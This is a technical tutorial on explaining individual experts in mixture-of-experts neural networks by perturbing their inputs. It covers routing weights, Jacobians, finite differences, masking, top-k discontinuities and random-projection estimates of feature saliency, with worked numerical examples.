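# Explaining individual experts in mixture-of-experts models by perturbing their inputs

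## Experts, routers and feature saliency

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which several sub-networks, called experts, share the work of a layer. For each input, a small component called the router computes how much weight each expert's output receives. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes this design as the dominant choice for scaling up language models, because a model can have a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them on any one word.

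One way to learn what an expert does is to change its input one feature at a time, either altering the feature slightly or deleting it, and record how the expert's output changes. This gives each feature a score for how strongly the output depends on it.

### The layer

For an input x, the layer computes

y(x) = Σ_e g_e(x) f_e(x)

where the sum runs over all experts e. The function f_e is the expert itself, a network with its own parameters. The number g_e(x) is its routing weight, which the router computes from the same input. Their product, g_e(x) f_e(x), is the expert's contribution to the layer's output.

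The input can be a row of a table, a stretch of sensor readings or a piece of an image. In a language model, it is a hidden state, the vector of numbers that earlier layers computed for one token (a word or a fragment of a word). A feature is any part of the input that gets a score: a column, a time step, an image patch, a token, or a direction in the hidden state.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the standard layer, in which the router multiplies the input by a matrix to get one score per expert. The router then applies a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Three experts with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the router stops there, every expert runs on every input, which is called soft routing.

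Top-k routing keeps only the k experts with the highest scores and gives the others a weight of zero. Experts with zero weight do not have to run, which saves computation. The open language model gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of the 32 experts in each layer, and the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B runs 8 of 64.

Published descriptions differ on whether the softmax comes before or after the low scores are discarded, which matters when the input is perturbed. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, discard the low scores first and apply the softmax to the rest. With k = 2, the example above then gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In the version Lasy and colleagues describe, the softmax comes first, so the remaining weights are 0.67 and 0.24 and don't add up to one. The selected experts' weights then also depend on the scores of experts that never ran.

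Under either version, a slight change of input can make two experts swap places at the cutoff, which makes the layer's output jump. Shazeer and colleagues called these discontinuities "theoretically scary" but said they had not seen them cause a problem in practice, by which they presumably meant in training. The discontinuities are a greater concern for a method that works by making slight changes to the input.

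### Why people expected experts to be readable

The mixture-of-experts idea dates from around 1990. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) used it mainly to reduce interference between subtasks, rather than to make networks more readable. When one network learns several subtasks, weight changes that help with one tend to spoil another, so the network learns slowly and generalizes poorly. The paper used separate experts and a gating network (the older name for a router), so that a wrong answer changes only the gate and the experts responsible for it.

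The way experts are trained affects how easily one can be interpreted on its own. Before 1991, systems compared the desired answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs. Each expert had to cancel the error left by the others, so many experts ended up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues (1991) changed the error function so that each expert had to produce the whole answer by itself. The experts then competed, and the system tended to assign each case to a single expert. Modern layers add up the weighted outputs and train on the result, which is closer to the arrangement Jacobs and colleagues rejected. An expert in such a layer may compute a correction to the other experts' outputs, and that correction makes little sense alone.

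Their test case used four vowels from 75 speakers, with each sound reduced to two numbers, its first and second formants (resonant frequencies of the vocal tract). Each expert could only draw a straight line through this plane. Some experts learned to separate one overlapping pair of vowels and some the other pair. In every simulation with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with a weight of practically zero. Plotting an expert's line was enough to explain it, but this isn't possible when the input has thousands of dimensions.

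At about the same time, Jacobs and Jordan made the link to interpretability explicit in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, where they remarked that local approximation, which means fitting a function region by region, tends to produce interpretable representations. In one of their experiments, a network saw one of nine objects at one of nine places on a simulated retina and had to report either what the object was or where it was. Two of the three experts had hidden units (36 and 18), and the third had none. The expert without hidden units always took over the "where" task, which a linear network can solve, and one of the larger experts took the "what" task. The gate's only input was the task label, which made this clean division easier to learn.

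Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, revived the idea in 2017 to build larger models. Their layers had up to thousands of experts, and their models had up to 137 billion parameters. They reported that the experts became highly specialized by syntax or meaning, and they printed examples from three experts in a translation model with 2,048 experts in a layer. One received words about research and innovation, another received the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" or "taken a leading", and the third received words for speed. The examples are striking, but three experts are a tiny sample. The researchers also found the examples by sorting inputs by routing weight, so they are evidence of what the router sent to each expert, but not of what the expert did with it.

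Results like these raised the hope that dividing work among experts would make large networks understandable. If one expert handles medical text and another mathematics, a person could follow the model's work by watching which experts run. Herbst and colleagues describe a second reason for this hope. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Running only a few experts on each input might reduce the pressure for neurons to double up in this way. Studies disagree about whether the hope has come true. Lasy and colleagues find experts that each cover many unrelated topics, while Herbst and colleagues find experts with narrow, describable tasks. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) treats the disagreement as unresolved.

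Some researchers avoid the problem by building experts that a person can read directly. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) combines decision trees and other simple classifiers using a softmax gate. Experts that are neural networks have to be explained by changing the input and observing how the output responds.

### Derivatives, Jacobians and masking

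Take a toy expert with two inputs and one output:

f(x1, x2) = x1² + 5·x2

At the input (3, 2), the output of f is 19. Raising x1 to 3.01 while keeping x2 fixed changes the output to 19.0601. The change in output divided by the change in input, 0.0601 / 0.01 = 6.01, is a finite difference. As the step gets smaller, this ratio approaches 6, which is the partial derivative of f with respect to x1. The partial derivative with respect to x2 is 5. A partial derivative can change with the input. At (1, 2), the one with respect to x1 is 2.

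A real expert returns many numbers. Its Jacobian, J_e(x), is the table of all its partial derivatives at the input x, with a row for each output and a column for each input. If the toy expert had a second output, x1·x2, its Jacobian at (3, 2) would have the rows (6, 5) and (2, 3). An expert in a language model takes in and returns vectors with thousands of entries, so its Jacobian has millions of cells, too many to read directly.

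A saliency score condenses the table into a single number for each feature, which measures how strongly a chosen quantity responds to that feature. Squaring the entries of each column, adding them up and taking the square root gives 6.3 for x1 and 5.8 for x2. Adding up the absolute values instead gives 8 for both. Even in a two-by-two table, then, the ranking of the features depends on the rule used to compute the score.

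Abe and Asai (2025), in *Towards a perturbation-based explanation for medical AI as differentiable programs*, propose the Jacobian as an explanation for medical models. They define a perturbation as a small change in the features of one input, such as one patient's record. They list as practical advantages that the method works on a model that is already trained, needs no further data, and gives an answer for the individual case instead of an average over a dataset. They also prove that one can compute the Jacobian of a layered network at any given input by multiplying the Jacobians of its layers, as long as each layer's activation function has a computable Jacobian. Their preliminary study addresses whether the Jacobian is available, not whether a doctor learns anything from it.

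Abe and Asai treat a model as a whole, but for a single expert the multiplication covers only that expert's layers. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (2026) already uses Jacobians of single experts to measure local sensitivity.

Masking, a cruder operation, replaces a feature or group of features with zero, an average value or random noise, and measures the full change in the output. Setting x1 to zero in the toy expert lowers the first output from 19 to 10, a drop of 9. Setting x2 to zero lowers it to 9, a drop of 10. Masking therefore ranks x2 above x1, the reverse of the ranking given by the derivatives.

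Both rankings are valid. A small perturbation estimates the slope at the input, while masking compares the output there with the output at a distant point, so its result depends on the choice of that point. For example, if the average value of x2 were 1.5, replacing x2 with that average would lower the output by only 2.5.

### What "attends to" can mean

Researchers often ask what an expert "attends to". This loose use of the phrase is unrelated to the attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Attention moves information between positions in a text and is a separate part of the network. In the transformers that Herbst and colleagues analyse, the attention part and the expert part each add their own update to the hidden state. An expert receives the hidden state of one position and has no attention weights to inspect.

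The phrase can also refer to several different facts about an expert. *Beyond Routing* (2026), a study of vision models, separates what the gate sends to each expert from what each expert responds to most strongly. Herbst and colleagues give a reason to keep the two apart: an expert selected to process a token may still return a vector close to zero.

Counting how often each expert runs also gives limited insight into what the experts have learned. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes this criticism of work on usage patterns and load balancing. In that study's model, all the experts run during training, with their outputs weighted by the gate, but only one runs at inference. A question about an expert's influence therefore needs to specify whether it concerns training or inference.

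Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand and somebody asks whether expert 7 attends to temperature. Before computing anything, one has to turn this into a question with a measurable answer, such as how much expert 7's output changes on the winter days in the test set when the temperature reading rises by 0.1 degrees and the routing weights stay at their original values. Asking about the router's choice of expert 7, or about the expert's contribution, could give a different answer on the same data.

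From there the procedure runs in this order:

1. Choose the quantity to explain: the expert's selection, its output or its contribution.
2. Compute the sensitivities over a set of inputs and reduce them to one score per feature.
3. Look for inputs where small steps mislead, for example those close to a switch between experts.
4. Mask larger parts of the input and see whether the ranking of features survives.
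5. Compare the experts with one another by their scores.
6. In a language model, relate the scores to text, since the expert's input there is a hidden state and not a word.
7. Test whether the scores are faithful, meaning that they match what the expert in fact relies on, and only then decide which conclusions they support.

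## Choosing what to explain: selection, output or contribution

The question of which features matter to an expert has three versions, and each has its own derivative.

- **Selection.** Which features lead the router to choose the expert, or to give it more weight? The answer is the gradient of the routing weight, ∇g_e(x), which lists the partial derivatives of that one number.
- **Output.** Which features does the expert's output respond to? The answer is the expert Jacobian, J_e(x).
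- **Contribution.** Which features change what the expert adds to the layer's output? The answer is the derivative of the product g_e(x) f_e(x).

Software will return plausible scores whether one explains an expert's selection, output or contribution, so the choice between them is easy to skip. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a feature score has no fixed meaning until one states which quantity it explains and what is held constant. Even small differences in the quantity matter. Nguyen scored the prompt tokens of 120 questions by their effect on the next word OLMoE-1B-7B produced, separately measuring the effect on the word's raw score, its probability and the logarithm of its probability. The three rankings of prompt tokens had rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These scores describe the whole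 model rather than a single expert, but a probability and its logarithm are much more closely related than an expert's selection and its output.

### The product rule

Suppose a small change in the input changes an expert's routing weight from g to g + Δg and its output from f to f + Δf. The new contribution is

(g + Δg)(f + Δf) = gf + g·Δf + f·Δg + Δg·Δf

The last term is a product of two small numbers, so it shrinks faster than the others as the change gets smaller. Dropping it and dividing by the size of the change gives the product rule:

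∇(g_e f_e) = g_e ∇f_e + f_e ∇g_e

For an expert with many outputs, the Jacobian J_e replaces ∇f_e. The second term becomes a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the expert's i-th output times the derivative of the routing weight with respect to feature j.

The term g_e J_e is the expert's own sensitivity, scaled by its routing weight. The term with ∇g_e is the effect of rerouting, scaled by the expert's current output. Under fixed routing the weight can't change, so only g_e J_e remains. For any one input, this ranks the features exactly as J_e does, since g_e multiplies every entry by the same number. Rankings based on averages over many inputs can differ, because inputs with a high routing weight count for more. Free routing keeps both terms, so it measures how changing a feature in the running model would change the expert's contribution to the output, through both the expert's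 own output and its routing weight.

*Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* writes out this rule for a whole layer, then drops the router's gradient to isolate what each expert has learned. Its results on local sensitivity therefore assume fixed routing, and the paper warns that they do not cover the router's sensitivity or the stability of its choices.

### Two experts and three features

Take two experts,

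f_A = 3x1 + x2
f_B = −x1 + 2x2

and a soft router that looks only at x3. Expert A gets the weight g_A = sigmoid(2x3), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and expert B gets g_B = 1 − g_A. This is the same as a softmax over the router scores 2x3 and 0.

At the input (1, 1, 0), expert A outputs 4, expert B outputs 1, and both weights are 0.5, so the layer outputs 2.5. The slope of the sigmoid at zero is 0.25, and the factor 2 inside it doubles this to 0.5. The gradient of A's contribution is

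0.5 × (3, 1, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5, 2)

| Question about expert A | Quantity | x1 | x2 | x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | g_A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output | f_A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution, fixed routing | g_A f_A, with g_A held at 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contribution, free routing | g_A f_A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

With free routing, the top feature for A's contribution is x3, which expert A never uses. The score correctly reflects that raising x3 from 0 to 0.1 raises A's weight to about 0.55 and its contribution from 2 to about 2.2, but it does not describe A's computation.

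The routing term also depends on the size of the expert's output, so it can grow even when the layer's sensitivity to the input doesn't change. Adding a constant 10 to both experts' outputs raises the layer's output by exactly 10 at every input, because the weights sum to one, and leaves its gradient unchanged. But the x3 score for A's contribution rises from 2 to 7 and the score for B's falls from −0.5 to −5.5, while their sum stays at 1.5. The effect of x3 on the layer, here (4 − 1) × 0.5, depends on the difference between the two experts' outputs, so it's worth checking a large routing term for one expert against the total for all of them.

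### Jumps under top-k routing

Under top-1 routing, the router selects one of the same experts and gives it a weight of 1. It picks A when x3 is positive and B when x3 is negative. At (1, 1, 0.001), the layer outputs 4 and its gradient is (3, 1, 0). At (1, 1, −0.001), it outputs 1 and its gradient is (−1, 2, 0). The derivative with respect to x3 is zero at both points, but moving between them changes the output by 3, as much as changing x1 by 1 does while A is selected.

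A smaller step doesn't solve the problem. If the step crosses zero, the change in output divided by the step is 30 for a step of 0.1 and 3,000 for a step of 0.001. If the step doesn't cross zero, the ratio is 0. None of these ratios is a useful estimate of how much x3 matters.

When a top-k layer runs several experts, differentiating it captures only part of the effect of free routing. *ProbMoE* (2026) explains that standard training treats the selected set as fixed and passes gradients only through the softmax weights of the experts in that set. The gradient therefore includes shifts of weight among the selected experts but not the replacement of one expert by another. To include replacements, one has to change the input by a finite amount and run the router again.

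If the softmax comes before the cutoff, as in the version that Lasy and colleagues describe, the expert selected by top-1 routing keeps a weight below 1. In the example, A's weight just above x3 = 0 would be 0.5, and the derivative of its contribution with respect to x3 would be 2, as with soft routing. The layer's output would still drop from 2 to 0.5 at the switch, and no derivative includes that drop.

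*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a top-k layer is smooth except where a selected and an unselected expert tie at the cutoff. These ties take up zero volume in the input space, so almost every input has a well-defined gradient. But an input that follows a random walk reaches a tie in finite time with probability one, and the first tie it reaches involves just two experts.

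They also looked for jumps in a trained four-layer image classifier with 32 experts and top-4 routing. They picked an input to the third layer and moved it across the nearest boundary at a right angle. The difference between the outputs on the two sides persisted as the step shrank towards zero. They had chosen this input because its jump was large, so the experiment shows that such jumps exist in trained networks but provides little evidence about their usual size. When they softly blended in experts whose scores fell just short of the cutoff, the jump disappeared without any change to the trained weights. Explanations computed after this repair describe the repaired layer rather than the original.

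Nguyen measured how much such switches disturb an explanation produced by Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. For a smooth function, the scores sum to the total change in output along the path, so any mismatch is change the method failed to account for. Nguyen ran the method on OLMoE for 60 questions, once with the router choosing experts anew at every step of the path and once with the experts fixed to those chosen at the real input. The weights of the chosen experts could vary in both cases.

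| Steps along the path | Median mismatch, experts chosen anew | Median mismatch, choice locked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

The percentages are relative to the change in output. Most of the mismatch evidently comes from switching between experts, though 17% remains without it. Pilot runs on Mixtral and a Qwen model gave similar but less clear results. In a test that deletes tokens in order of their scores, the token rankings did better than random rankings for 91% of the words explained, despite the large mismatch. Locking the choice of experts, however, means the scores describe a model that would use the same experts for a blank input as for the real one.

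Under top-k routing, an explanation of selection should target the router scores before the cutoff rather than g_A. With top-1 routing and a weight of 1, the gradient of g_A is zero wherever it exists, which would wrongly suggest that no feature affects the choice. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines the top-k routing margin as the gap between the k-th highest score and the next one. An error in the router's state that leaves the choice unchanged where this margin is wide can alter it where the margin is narrow.

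For a single expert, the corresponding quantity is its own score minus the score it has to beat. In the example, A's margin over B is 2x3, and the gradient (0, 0, 2) correctly identifies x3. When the router is a matrix, this gradient is the difference between two rows of that matrix, and it stays the same until a different expert has the score to beat.

### Experts that did not run

An expert outside the top k contributes nothing, and a small enough change to the input doesn't alter that. At (1, 1, 0.1) under top-1 routing, the gradient of B's contribution is therefore (0, 0, 0), although B's Jacobian is (−1, 2, 0). The zeros mean that B did not run. Averaging such zeros into an expert's scores over a test set will make a rarely chosen expert look insensitive to every input feature.

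In practice, an expert that the router doesn't select produces no output, so seeing how it would respond means bypassing the router and running it anyway. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) did this for three language models, using about 3,000 tokens for each. For every token, the study ran the first stage of all the experts and compared the selected ones with the rest. This stage multiplies the hidden state by two matrices, the gate and up projections (the gate projection is part of the expert and separate from the router).

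In OLMoE, the selected experts produced larger vectors from both matrices in every layer. In the Qwen model, their gate vectors were larger in every layer, but their up vectors were slightly smaller on average. In the DeepSeek model, their up vectors were larger on average, while the difference for the gate vectors was small and varied between layers. Selected experts therefore often have a stronger internal response, but one can't infer the response from selection alone.

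Ordinary top-k training adjusts an expert's parameters only to the inputs that the router sends it, so the expert's responses to other inputs in forced runs are extrapolation. Forced runs are fine for comparing several experts on identical inputs, but they poorly describe what the deployed model does. The safest course is to report separate scores for the inputs an expert normally receives and those it was forced to process.

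A few designs select experts based on their responses. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) describes one called Autonomy-of-Experts, in which all the experts begin processing a token and only those with the largest activations finish. Every expert therefore produces at least a partial response, but the computation done by the experts that don't finish is wasted, and this waste grows with the number of experts.

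### A controller whose coefficients one can read

The difference between selection and output is easiest to see when both are linear. In *SMoSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for simulated robots with eight linear experts and a linear top-1 router that gives the selected expert a weight of exactly 1. Each expert multiplies the robot's state by a matrix, which is the expert's Jacobian at every input. The router's matrix contains the gradient of every expert's score. These matrices give the sensitivities without any perturbation, and the extrapolation problem largely goes away because a linear expert has the same sensitivities on inputs it never receives.

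One of their tasks is Reacher, in which an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target. The trained controller relies almost entirely on four variables: the target's coordinates, x_T and y_T, and the fingertip's offsets from the target, Δx and Δy. For Expert 5, the paper gives this router score and these torques for the two joints:

S_5 ≈ 3.5 Δx
τ_1 ≈ 5.9 y_T − 5.2 Δy
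τ_2 ≈ −3.4 x_T + 13 y_T

The score depends on Δx, and the two torques depend on three other variables, none of which appears in the score. Δx therefore plays the same role as x3 in the two-expert example, but here the controller learned this structure.

However, the score alone doesn't settle when Expert 5 runs, because it has to beat seven others. Suppose Δx is 0.2 and both y_T and Δy are zero. With the printed coefficients, Expert 5 scores 0.7. The runner-up is Expert 4, whose score is 4.1 y_T + 2.1 Δx − 6.0 Δy, or 0.42 here. Expert 5's margin is therefore

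S_5 − S_4 ≈ 1.4 Δx − 4.1 y_T + 6.0 Δy

and its largest coefficient belongs to Δy. Lowering Δy by 0.1 hands control to Expert 4. Raising it by 0.1 hands control to Expert 8, whose score contains the term 10.3 Δy. So Δy has a strong influence on whether Expert 5 runs, even though it is missing from Expert 5's own score, and it also drives the first torque. The clean separation in the printed formulas is partly an effect of looking at one score without its rivals.

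The choice of variables also matters. Δy is the fingertip's y-coordinate minus the target's, so moving the target up while the fingertip stays still raises y_T and lowers Δy. Expert 5's first torque then rises by 11.1 per unit, the sum of the two effects (5.9 and 5.2). Raising y_T while holding Δy fixed means moving the fingertip with the target.

The trained matrices are exact, but the published formulas are rounded and omit small coefficients. There is also at least one error. In the formula for Expert 1, the first torque increases with x_T, but the accompanying text describes a push in the opposite direction. Making the controller readable also reduced its performance somewhat. On Reacher, where a reward closer to zero is better, it averaged −5.49, compared with −3.75 for a much larger conventional network. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it scored about 7,300, compared with 11,800.

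### Router scores and responses in vision experts

Comparing selection with response requires measurements when the experts are nonlinear. *Beyond Routing* measured both in image models with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which run on each image. Every image passes through the first three blocks of a convolutional network, and their output goes to the router. Each expert has its own copy of the remaining two blocks and of a final readout stage. Experts are narrower in the models that have more of them, which keeps every model at about 46 million parameters. The models were trained on 100,000 unlabelled photographs from the STL10 dataset to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar representations. To check stability, the study also trained ten models with each number of experts from different random starting points.

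The study used a technique from neuroscience to find each expert's "most exciting inputs". It bypassed the router, ran every image through every expert, and ranked the images for each expert by the Euclidean length of its readout vector. The images came from the STL10 test set, which has 8,000 images in ten classes, and from THINGS, which has 26,107 images of 1,854 kinds of object. Using THINGS changed some of the conclusions. For example, one expert that seemed to prefer deer on STL10 turned out to respond to grainy, finely textured images.

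The researchers then plotted each expert's router score against its response size, and reported that the two were not linearly related for any expert. They also tried to predict both quantities from 66 properties of the THINGS objects, derived from human similarity judgements. For the four-expert model, the strongest predictors and the share of variance explained (r²) were as follows.

| Expert | Predictors of router score | r² | Predictors of response size | r² |
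| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | furnishings, electronics, metallic | 0.48 | electronics, black, transport | 0.14 |
| 1 | animals, powdery or earthy, food | 0.53 | fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animals | 0.13 |
| 2 | furnishings, transport, electronics | 0.54 | transport, long or thin, electronics | 0.20 |
| 3 | animals, food, body parts | 0.42 | animals, body parts, flying or sky | 0.14 |

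Expert 1 shows most clearly why the two questions should be separated. The router sends it animals, but fine patterns better predict the size of its response. The difference is smaller for the other experts, and every expert has at least one property that appears in both lists. The human properties also explain at most a fifth of the variation in response size, so the labels in that column describe little of what the experts do. The claim about linearity rests on scatterplots, which can rule out a tight straight line but not a weaker association. Because the study forced all images through all experts, some of an expert's strongest responses may be to images it would never normally receive.

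Language models don't show one consistent pattern either. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) compared router scores with the length of the experts' output vectors. In Mixtral, the two experts the router chose usually had the longest output vectors. The link was less clear in a DeepSeek model and absent in Grok.

Response size is also distinct from the output sensitivity J_e. Expert A in the two-expert example has the gradient (3, 1, 0) whether its output is 4 or 400, and an image can produce a very long readout vector that hardly changes when the image does. The vision study shows that router scores poorly predict how strongly an expert responds, but identifying the features that the response depends on requires derivatives or perturbations of the input.

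## Computing the sensitivities and reducing them to scores

To explain an expert's output, one runs the expert directly on slightly changed inputs, without the router, and measures how the output changes. Multiplying these sensitivities by the gate weight g_e(x) gives the sensitivities of the expert's contribution when routing is held fixed.

### The sensitivity tensor

The sensitivities form a four-way table, the sensitivity tensor S. Its entry S[n, e, j, i] is the change in output j of expert e, per unit of feature i, at input x_n. With central differences, it is

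S[n, e, j, i] = (f_e,j(x_n + h_i u_i) − f_e,j(x_n − h_i u_i)) / (2h_i)

where f_e,j is the expert's j-th output and h_i is the step for feature i. The vector u_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so adding h_i u_i changes only that feature. For one input and one expert, the entries form an estimate of the expert Jacobian J_e(x_n).

A forward difference compares the expert's output for the raised input with its output for the original input, rather than for a lowered copy. It gave 6.01 for x1 in the toy expert x1² + 5·x2, whereas the central difference gives exactly 6. In a central difference, the errors from the upward and downward steps partly cancel, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of the step. They cancel completely for a quadratic function such as the toy expert.

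The full procedure is:

1. Choose N inputs and record the routing weights g_e(x_n) for each.
2. Compute each feature's standard deviation σ_i over a reference dataset, and set h_i to a small fraction of it.
3. For each input and feature, make one copy with the feature raised by h_i and one with it lowered by h_i.
4. Run each expert on both copies and divide the difference in each output by 2h_i.
5. Reduce the outputs to one number per feature, and add this number, times g_e(x_n), to a running total for that expert and feature.
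6. Divide each total by the sum of the expert's routing weights.

Under top-k routing, any expert with a weight of zero can be skipped, since it adds nothing to its own total. Randomness such as dropout must be turned off or kept identical in both runs. Otherwise, the formula divides random noise by a very small number.

The running totals matter because the tensor quickly becomes too large to store. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* computed full Jacobians for eight experts with 64 inputs and 64 outputs each, which makes about 17 million entries for its batch of 512 inputs. For 64 experts with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs each, 1,000 tokens would produce 268 billion entries.

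### Automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation computes the same tensor without a step size. The software applies the chain rule to every elementary operation the program performs, and combines the results into a derivative that is accurate to the computer's precision. For an expert with one hidden layer, f(x) = W2·a(W1·x), this amounts to

J = W2 D W1

where W1 and W2 are the weight matrices, a is the activation function, applied to each hidden unit separately, and D is a diagonal matrix holding its slope at each unit.

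The calculation can run in forward or reverse mode. Forward mode starts from one feature and tracks its effect on every later quantity, so each pass produces one column of the Jacobian. Reverse mode first runs the expert normally, then works back from one output to all the features, so each backward pass produces one row. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, is reverse mode applied to the training error. Abe and Asai multiply the layer Jacobians in a forward calculation, which also handles activation functions such as softmax, where each output depends on several inputs.

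Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) write in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that one such pass typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the function. They timed the gradient of a physics formula with 50 variables and a single output. Finite differences took 29 times as long as the formula itself, forward mode took 7.7 times as long, and reverse mode took about twice as long. The ratios depend on the function and the software, but reverse mode is much faster whenever there are many features and few outputs. However, it needs more memory because it has to keep the intermediate values of the forward run.

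Computing a network's Jacobian by central differences takes 2n runs for n inputs, because each run returns all the outputs. The survey's figure of 2mn evaluations, where m is the number of outputs, counts each output separately.

### Estimating column norms with random projections

An expert in a language model has thousands of outputs, so even reverse mode needs thousands of backward passes per token to compute the full Jacobian. But a saliency score usually needs only the length of each column, which one can estimate without building the matrix.

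We multiply each output by a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and add up the results. One backward pass from this sum computes, for every feature, the signed sum of the entries in that feature's column of the Jacobian. The square of this signed sum equals the sum of the column's squared entries plus cross terms. The cross terms average to zero over random signs, so the average square is the squared length of the column.

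The two-output toy expert has a Jacobian with rows (6, 5) and (2, 3). If both signs are equal, the pass returns 8 for x1 and 8 for x2, up to sign. If they differ, it returns 4 and 2, again up to sign. The squares average to (64 + 16)/2 = 40 for x1 and (64 + 4)/2 = 34 for x2, and their square roots, about 6.3 and 5.8, are the exact column lengths. The squares have to be averaged before taking the root, because averaging 8 and 4 directly would give 6 for x1, which is too low.

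Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, developed this kind of estimate to penalize large Jacobians during training. They used random vectors of length one, so their result has to be multiplied by the number of outputs. One of the paper's formulas omits this factor, although its algorithm includes it. With batches of 100 images of handwritten digits, one projection per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation, and training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty.

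Explanations need more projections than this. Training averages the errors over a batch and over many updates, and its penalty uses the norm of the whole Jacobian. A score for one feature at one input doesn't have this averaging. If a column has many entries of similar size, estimating its squared length with R projections gives a relative error of about √(2/R). The error is 35% for R = 16, and reducing it to 10% takes R = 200. A score for a whole dataset can need only a few projections per input, because averaging over many inputs also reduces the error.

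*What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) applied the method to robot-control models that predict future video and actions together, measuring how strongly a planned movement depends on the visual features the model receives. Each plan consists of 224 numbers, so an exact calculation would take 224 backward passes through a ten-step sampling process. The study instead split the numbers into three groups (translation, rotation and gripper) and used eight projections per group, or 24 passes, for eight of its nine test situations and sixteen per group for the ninth. It also kept the random sampling noise fixed. The "action expert" in these models always runs, so the study is a precedent for the estimator but not for its use on routed experts.

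### Choosing a method

The table counts passes for one expert and one input. A graphics processor can run many of them in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

| Method | Passes needed | 30 features, 1 output | 2,048 features, 2,048 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central differences | 2 forward per feature | 60 | 4,096 |
| Forward mode | 1 per feature | 30 | 2,048 |
| Reverse mode | 1 backward per output | 1 | 2,048 |
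| 16 random projections | 1 backward per projection | no benefit | 16 |

Reverse mode is the obvious choice for an expert with few outputs. For an expert with many outputs, random projections are the obvious choice if the score needs only the lengths of the Jacobian's columns. If the sign of each entry matters, one has to compute the rows or columns themselves.

Finite differences make sense when the software can run the expert but not differentiate it, which is common for models compiled or compressed for deployment. Freezing a model's parameters does not prevent differentiation with respect to the input. If the model is a black box that returns only the final answer, no method can isolate a single expert, because that requires access to the expert's output.

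Differences also suit discrete features, if they are taken between values that can occur. A column that records whether a customer owns a house is either 0 or 1, so a derivative at 0 describes the effect of a fractional change that can't occur. It's better to run the expert with 0 and with 1 and subtract the outputs. For experts built from decision trees, small steps fail for every feature, because a tree's output is constant between its split points and the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

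### The step size

A finite difference equals the average slope between its two endpoints, which can differ from the slope at every point in between. For example, ReLU, a common activation function, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of 0 below x = 1 and a slope of 1 above it. If the endpoints are on either side of x = 1, the average slope is between 0 and 1.

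At x = 0.95, the function is zero. A forward step of 0.1 ends at 1.05, where the function is 0.05, so the estimated slope is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. But the derivative is 0 at 0.95 and 1 just beyond the kink. A central difference with the same step gives 0.25, and any step smaller than 0.05 gives 0.

All of these answers are correct for their step sizes. The estimate of 0.5 predicts the effect of raising x by 0.1, and the derivative predicts the effect of raising it by 0.01. If a sensor has a typical error of 0.1, the larger step may be more relevant to its user. The result depends on the step size, so a report should include both.

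The problem is milder on a smooth function. Softplus, log(1 + e^x), is a smooth version of ReLU, and its slope at x = 1 is 0.7311. A forward difference with a step of 0.1 gives 0.7407, and a central difference with the same step gives 0.7309. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses softplus to show that the error grows again when the step becomes very small. The computer rounds both outputs, and subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error.

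This happens at larger step sizes in the low-precision formats that large models often use. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the available numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the toy expert returned its output in this format, the 19.0601 it produces at x1 = 3.01 would round to 19, the same as at x1 = 3. The estimated derivative would be 0 instead of 6, while a step of 0.1 would give 6.25.

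For central differences in 32-bit arithmetic, about 0.01 standard deviations of the feature is a sensible starting step. Repeating the calculation on a sample of inputs, with steps three times larger and three times smaller, checks whether the scores depend on this choice. If a score changes substantially, there is a kink or strong curvature nearby, or the step is so small that rounding error dominates. Where automatic differentiation is available, comparing its results with the central differences on a few features helps to catch programming errors.

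### From the tensor to one score per expert and feature

The tensor still has an entry for every input and every output. A reasonable default for reducing it to one score is

s_e,i = σ_i · Σ_n g_e(x_n) · √((1/m) Σ_j S[n, e, j, i]²) / Σ_n g_e(x_n)

where m is the number of outputs. In words, take the root mean square over the outputs, average it over the inputs using the expert's routing weights, and multiply by the feature's standard deviation. Each part of the formula involves a choice that can change the ranking of the features.

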